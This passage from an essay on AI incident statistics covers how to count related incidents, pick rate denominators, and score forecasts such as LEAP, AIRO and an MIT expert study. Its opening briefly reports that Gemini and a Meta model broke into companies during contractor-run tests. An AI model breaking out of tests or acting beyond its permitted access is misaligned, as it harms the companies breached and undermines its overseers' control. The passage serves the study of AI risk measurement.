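The AI Incident Database's rules require a variant to involve the same system, so the Meta case can't be a variant of the Google case. The editors would more naturally record two incidents and link them as related. They could also add separate entries for the three companies that Gemini broke into, if each break-in had its own documented date, victim or consequences. Atherton and McGregor warn against adding such entries just to increase the number of records.

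The right number depends on the question. An insurer that pays each victim needs to count four. Someone studying how often frontier models break out of tests might count two, or test runs if the data exist. For judging a forecaster, the cases are closer to one observation than to four, because outcomes with a shared cause carry less information than independent ones. If a flaw in the contractor's test setup made both break-ins possible, a forecaster who underestimated the risk made only one mistake.

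But a shared contractor doesn't prove a shared flaw. The two tests may have failed for different reasons, or both models may have had a tendency that would have appeared in anyone's tests. Recording the company breached, the model, the developer and the contractor for every case would let an analyst count each way and show whether the conclusion changes. For the "hundreds" of breached systems in 2026, the count by developer would be four.

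### Choosing a denominator

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, you divide it by a measure of how many chances there were for an incident. Aviation usually uses distance flown, and the AI Incident Database notes that deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970 by that measure. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the choice of measure can even reverse the trend. The figures in this table are invented.

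| Denominator | First year | Second year | Incidents per unit, first year | Incidents per unit, second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | +100% |
| Models in use | 20 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.32 | +60% |
| Deployments | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −50% |
| Agent hours (millions) | 10 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −80% |

All four rows are based on the same incidents, 4 in the first year and 8 in the second. The number of incidents doubled, while the rate per hour of agent work fell to a fifth of what it had been.

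Incidents per year is the right measure for a government deciding how many investigators to hire, and it matches most forecasting questions, which are about what will happen by a given date. But it is a poor base rate when use is growing quickly, because last year's count reflects much less activity than next year's will. Incidents per model suits questions about new releases, but it gives a model with a thousand users the same weight as one with a hundred million. Incidents per deployment has a similar problem, since one company's deployment may be a single chatbot and another's may be thousands of agents.

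Agent hours are the closest equivalent to aviation's passenger miles. But an hour spent summarizing documents counts the same as an hour spent with access to a bank's systems, so hours with access to sensitive systems would be a better measure. Outsiders usually have to rely on developers for these figures.

The denominator must also cover the same activity as the count. The Google and Meta break-ins happened during tests, so a meaningful rate would divide them by the number of test runs or hours of testing, not by hours of customer use. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share is not a safety rate, because its denominator grows whenever newspapers write more about AI companies' profits or products.

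The choice of denominator matters even when there are no incidents. Suppose two developers each report a year without an incident, but the first ran its agents for 1,000 hours and the second for 10 million. Both have an observed rate of zero. If the hours are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 incidents per 1,000 hours for the first and 3 per 10 million for the second. If the reports omit the hours, readers can't tell that the second developer's agents ran 10,000 times longer.

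## Current forecasts of AI incidents and how to report their record

Readers can't compare forecasts of AI harm by their probabilities alone, because forecasters use very different thresholds and deadlines. In 2026 the median expert on one panel gave a 62% chance to a major AI-driven harm, while a group of AI models put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47%. These figures are compatible because the first event requires only 50 deaths by the end of 2050, while the second requires more than 800 million by the end of 2030.

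### The LEAP panel

The 62% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also forecast when governments would restrict an AI release. In the same survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

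Assuming the event happens, the panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. They also gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, but the institute's wording leaves it unclear whether this figure makes the same assumption. If it does, the experts' overall chance of an event by 2031 is 15.5% (0.25 × 62%) rather than 25%. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2031 needs to know which figure is right, because if no event has happened by then, the Brier penalty is 0.024 for a forecast of 15.5% and 0.063 for one of 25%.

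The threshold for deaths is far lower than the threshold for damage. In a later project, the institute treated 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $110 million, about a thousandth of $100 billion. A bus crash that killed 50 people could count, while a cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would not.

### AIRO

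The 0.47% comes from that later project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard launched in September 2026. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with only one model per family (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline forecast is the median of the four.

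The table compares AIRO's forecasts of September 10, 2026 with the LEAP experts' answers to a similar question. Both concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
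| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, AIRO's figures are higher than even the experts' forecasts for rapid progress. But the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the median depends on which models are in the group. If a model that forecast 1% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall, without any change in the risk, from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%.

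A record of AIRO's forecasts therefore has to include the date of each number and the models used to produce it. On September 23, less than two weeks after the institute published the 6% figure, the economist Tim Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. A weekly update may have changed the forecast, but readers could confirm that only with a dated archive.

The forecasts of AIRO's four AI models also shouldn't be counted as four independent opinions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk concludes that the models' answers "are not independent judgments" and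 probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. If so, agreement between AIRO's models and a panel of experts is only weak evidence that either is right. The median of 10% in Kauk's study isn't comparable with AIRO's 6%, because Kauk's question had no deadline and described a different outcome.

Kauk also ran each model five times at each setting, and nearly half of the variation among single answers came from differences between these repeated runs. AIRO's models do research before answering, so their answers may vary more or less than this. Readers can't interpret a small weekly change in the dashboard without knowing how much the forecasts change when the same models answer twice on the same day.

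The institute cites ForecastBench, where the best AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters, as one reason to trust the models. That result is some evidence of general forecasting skill, but very little evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes decades away. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster says that AI systems take the test so often that one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

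AIRO's models also forecast what would happen if AI advanced faster than they expected. When each model assumed that the top score on the Epoch index in March 2027 would reach that model's own 75th-percentile forecast, the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, according to researchers at the institute, an AI model asked to adopt a fast-progress view merely raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out the implications. This may partly explain the increase.

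### MIT's study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities of catastrophe. This Delphi study surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that each of 24 risks might cause by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of reaching that level. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.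 Assuming organizations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

Several features of the study make these numbers higher than LEAP's or AIRO's:

- The $100 billion route to catastrophe is much easier than the million deaths. At AIRO's exchange rate, it equals about 45,000 deaths.
- The question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, asks how likely each level of harm is to occur "over the next 5 years". It doesn't say whether a single event must cause the harm. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and five such years would exceed $100 billion, though nobody knows how much of that AI causes.
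- The study reports means, and a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. Among the AI researchers in Kauk's comparison, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts. It doesn't mean the true risk probably lies in that range. Saeri and colleagues say the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that the participants had no forecasting track record.

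Readers also can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the 24 probabilities alone. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at least 89% (1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶). But the categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon made with AI could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". If the other catastrophes could happen only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this overall probability.

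### A model of incident counts

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon predicted how many incidents the AI Incident Database would record each year. The model extended the trend in past yearly totals, weighting recent years more heavily, and allowed the trend to change in 2021. Its 90% range for 2030 was about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, with a median of 1,902. The team described this as a 6- to 11-fold increase.

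That description compares 2030 with a total of 215, the figure for 2024 in the team's own table. Compared with the model's 2025 median of 302, the increase is only 4- to 8-fold.

The team tested the model by predicting each of three past years from the data before it. They compared the model with a naive baseline, which took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by the average recent growth rate.

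| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Baseline's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | Closer than the model |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The model also forecast too few incidents every time.

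All three totals fell inside the model's 90% ranges, but the team had adjusted the width of the ranges until they did. Even without that adjustment, three successes out of three would not rule out ranges that contain the true total only 37% of the time, since such ranges would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ is about 0.05). The test also covered only forecasts made one year ahead, while the forecast for 2030 extends five years past the 2025 estimate.

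The forecast depends on how many incidents the AI Incident Database's editors add, as well as on how many occur. By September 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1,697, covering every year since it began. The model's median for 2030 alone is higher and implies about five new incidents a day, roughly three times the rate at which editors were adding them in mid-2026. If the database doesn't expand its staff or automate more of the work, the recorded total could fall short of the forecast however many incidents happen.

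### When the forecasts can be scored

| Forecast | First possible score | Outcome that would count against it | What nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: 62% by 2050 | The day such an event happens, otherwise 2051 | No such event by the end of 2050 | Forecasts for levels of AI progress that don't occur |
| AIRO: 0.47% by 2030 | September 2027 for the one-year forecast of 0.01%, January 2031 for the 0.47% | A catastrophe | Forecasts that assume a level of AI progress that doesn't occur |
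| MIT study: at least 10% for 18 risks | September 2030 | Few or no catastrophic outcomes | The forecasts for whichever policies governments and companies don't adopt |
| Incident counts: 1,250 to 2,500 in 2030 | Early 2026 for the 2025 total, 2031 for the 2030 total | A total outside the range | How many incidents never reached the database |

The incident model's first result is for 2025. It predicted 302 incidents, but the count cited from Stanford's AI Index was 362, so the model was too low for a fourth time. Late additions to the database could widen the gap.

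Even in 2051, after 24 years, the single answer to LEAP's main question will be only weak evidence of whether the experts or the public forecast better. The experts gave the event a 62% chance, and the public gave it 35%. If it happens, the experts will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability the public did, and if it doesn't, the public will have given that outcome 1.7 times the probability the experts did.

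The evidence on AIRO will be weaker still. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that outcome will favour the LEAP experts' 0.3% over AIRO's 0.47% by 1.002 to 1. Survivors could score the forecast after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, unlike after extinction. But there are no comparable cases from which to build a record beforehand, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about extinction. AIRO's weekly updates don't solve this problem, because a year of updates gives 52 forecasts of nearly the same event.

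The MIT study's figures add up to at least 2.1 expected catastrophic outcomes by September 2030 (10% for each of 18 risks and 5% for each of the other six). If none occur, the experts probably overestimated the risk, but the evidence would be moderate, because even independent risks would produce no catastrophe up to 11% of the time, and overlapping ones would do so more often. Before anyone can score the study, judges would also have to agree on whether the world had suffered a "global breakdown of truth and trust", which the study defines as a catastrophic outcome. A loss of $50 billion would be hard to classify, since the "severe" level stops at $10 billion and the catastrophic one starts at $100 billion.

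LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses will provide evidence much sooner. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress by 2030 was slow, and $31 billion and $70 billion if it was rapid. Nobody will know until 2030 which assumption was correct, but a total of $50 billion for 2026 would show that both forecasts for that year were too low.

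Some widely quoted predictions cannot be scored. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that "something's eventually going to happen", meaning a major AI-enabled attack. He defined such an attack precisely but gave no deadline or probability, so no outcome could count against the prediction.

### Why AIRO's lower thresholds matter

AIRO also forecasts smaller harms from AI-related incidents, such as cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Harford says the thresholds start at a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. He points out that people can observe losses of this size and may learn something about larger risks from them.

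Suppose a forecaster gives each of five kinds of incident a 5% chance per year of passing the lowest threshold. Over six years, that makes 30 forecasts and 1.5 expected events. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, the chance of five or more events would be only 1.6%, so five events would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. No events would be weaker evidence that they were too high, favouring a rival who had said 1% by about 3.4 to 1. Over the same six years, a forecaster who gave the largest catastrophe a 0.01% chance per year would expect 0.0006 events.

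A good record at the lowest threshold would not validate AIRO's 6% for 2050, since small and large harms may have different causes, but a bad record would be a good reason to distrust it. If AI models repeatedly gave inaccurate probabilities for AI incidents that killed a thousand people, readers would have little reason to trust the same models' forecasts of incidents that killed 800 million.

The lower thresholds are also harder to resolve than they look. AIRO's questions concern cumulative harm, so a hundred incidents that cost $10 million each count as much as one that costs $1 billion, and somebody has to find and add up the small ones. Each threshold also combines deaths, illness and economic damage, so the answer may depend on how these are weighted against each other. The institute should therefore publish its running totals along with its forecasts.

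### An invented record

A forecaster who focuses on smaller incidents can build a record within a few years. Suppose such a forecaster answered 120 questions about AI incidents in 2025, with these results.

| First probability | Questions | Expected events | Events | Annulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2% | 50 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.5% | 20 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 3.0 | 5 | 2 |

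The forecaster expected three events, and five happened. To find how surprising that is, one can use the Poisson distribution with a mean of 3. The probability of four events or fewer is

e⁻³(1 + 3 + 3²/2 + 3³/6 + 3⁴/24) = 0.82

so a calibrated forecaster would see five or more about 18% of the time. That is no reason to reject the forecasts. Leaving out the two annulled questions lowers the expected number only to 2.98, and the answer is still 18%.

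The two annulled questions matter more if their events happened. Counting both as events, as in the worst-case audit described earlier, brings the total to seven, and a calibrated forecaster would see seven or more only 3% of the time. Whether the forecasts look calibrated therefore depends on two questions that the score excludes.

Suppose the same flaw, in software that three companies used, caused all three events in the 7.5% group. If we count those three questions as one, the forecaster expected 2.8 separate events and saw three. The next table shows how likely a calibrated forecaster would be to see at least as many events with each way of counting.

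| | Annulled questions left out | Both annulled questions counted as events |
|---|---|---|
| All events separate | 5 events: 18% | 7 events: 3% |
| Three events counted as one | 3 events: 54% | 5 events: 16% |

Counting the three events as one makes the forecaster look better calibrated, but it removes the evidence of skill. If all the events are separate, the likelihood ratio favours the forecaster by about 9 to 1 over a reference forecast of 2.5% for every question. This is mostly because three events fell among the questions with the highest probabilities, and each was three times as likely under the forecaster's 7.5% as under the reference. Counting the three as one removes two of those factors of three, which lowers the ratio to about 1 to 1.

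Forecasters should group all their questions by likely cause before the outcomes are known, and publish the groups with the forecasts. If they look for shared causes only among the events that happened, merging events can only lower the count, even though the questions that resolved as no may have had causes in common too.

### The report to publish

The forecaster could fit everything a reader needs on half a page. Further details in this example are invented too.

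| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | 120 questions about AI incidents in 2025. A public file lists every question, its first and last probability with dates, and its outcome. Late reports counted until June 30, 2026. |
| Expected and observed events | On the 118 scored questions, the first probabilities add up to 2.98 and the last to 3.7. Five events happened. Under calibration, five or more had an 18% chance, using first probabilities. |
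| Interval | The average first probability was 2.5%. The exact 95% limits on the true rate are 1.4% and 9.6%. |
| Reference forecast | 2.5% for every question, the base rate for 2022–2024, fixed in December 2024. Its Brier score was 0.041. The forecaster's was 0.039 for first probabilities and 0.030 for last. |
| Shared causes | One software flaw caused three events. Counting them once gives 3 events against 2.8 expected, limits of 0.5% and 7.4%, and no clear advantage over the reference. |
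| Coverage | 120 of 150 eligible questions (80%), including 5 of the 7 that resolved as yes. |
| Annulments | Two, both forecast at 1%. If both events happened, the total is 7, which had a 3% chance. |
| Known unscored misses | One. In March 2025 the forecaster told a newspaper that an AI system was "very unlikely" to shut down a hospital's records. It happened in May, and no question covered it. |
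| Strongest claim | The record doesn't show that the forecasts were too high or too low overall. It can't show whether they were better than the base rate, and it doesn't test probabilities below 1%. |

The report gives both first and last probabilities because they measure different abilities. After news of the software flaw, the forecaster raised three probabilities from 7.5% to 30%, and all three events then happened. These updates improved the Brier score by about a quarter, but the first probabilities are the better guide for a reader who wants months of warning.

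The final claim is modest because the interval is wide. If all the events were separate, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the forecaster's average probability. Calling the forecaster "well calibrated" would suggest much more precision than that.

### Does candour penalise honest forecasters?

A sensible objection is that nobody would volunteer such a report. A rival with the same results could publish one line saying that 96% of the forecasts were correct, since 113 of the 118 events didn't happen and every probability was below 50%. Someone who always said "no" could make the same claim, as Finley's critics showed, but many readers would still find the rival more impressive than the honest forecaster. A journalist might also quote the honest forecaster's 3% worst case as if it were the main result.

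The objection is valid for voluntary disclosure, which is a reason for forecasting sites, rather than forecasters, to publish most of the report. A site already has the first and last probabilities, the coverage and the annulments. It can publish these for everyone in the same format, with the official result first and the worst case clearly labelled as a bound, so that no forecaster gains an advantage by leaving them out. Organizations that pay for forecasts can also demand the full report before signing a contract.

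Identifying shared causes and unscored misses takes more judgment, and a forecaster can hide some of them. If a site lowered forecasters' rankings for every miss they reported, it would punish those who searched hardest for their own misses. Rankings should use only information the site collects for everyone. An outside reviewer could look for the rest by searching every forecaster's public statements in the same way, including interviews and social media posts.

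Publishers of incident data already admit to gaps, and their data are still useful. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, had 289 entries by November 17, 2026. It grades the evidence for each entry and classes only 146 as confirmed. According to its introduction, the list will have missed some attacks and got others wrong, and it counts published reports rather than all attacks. Readers can decide whether to include the 33 cases it marks as suspected.

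As long as disclosure is voluntary, comparisons will be somewhat unfair to forecasters who report their misses. Readers can reduce this unfairness by asking how each forecaster looked for misses before comparing the counts. A forecaster who reports four misses after checking a year of interviews may have a better record than one who reports none but didn't check.
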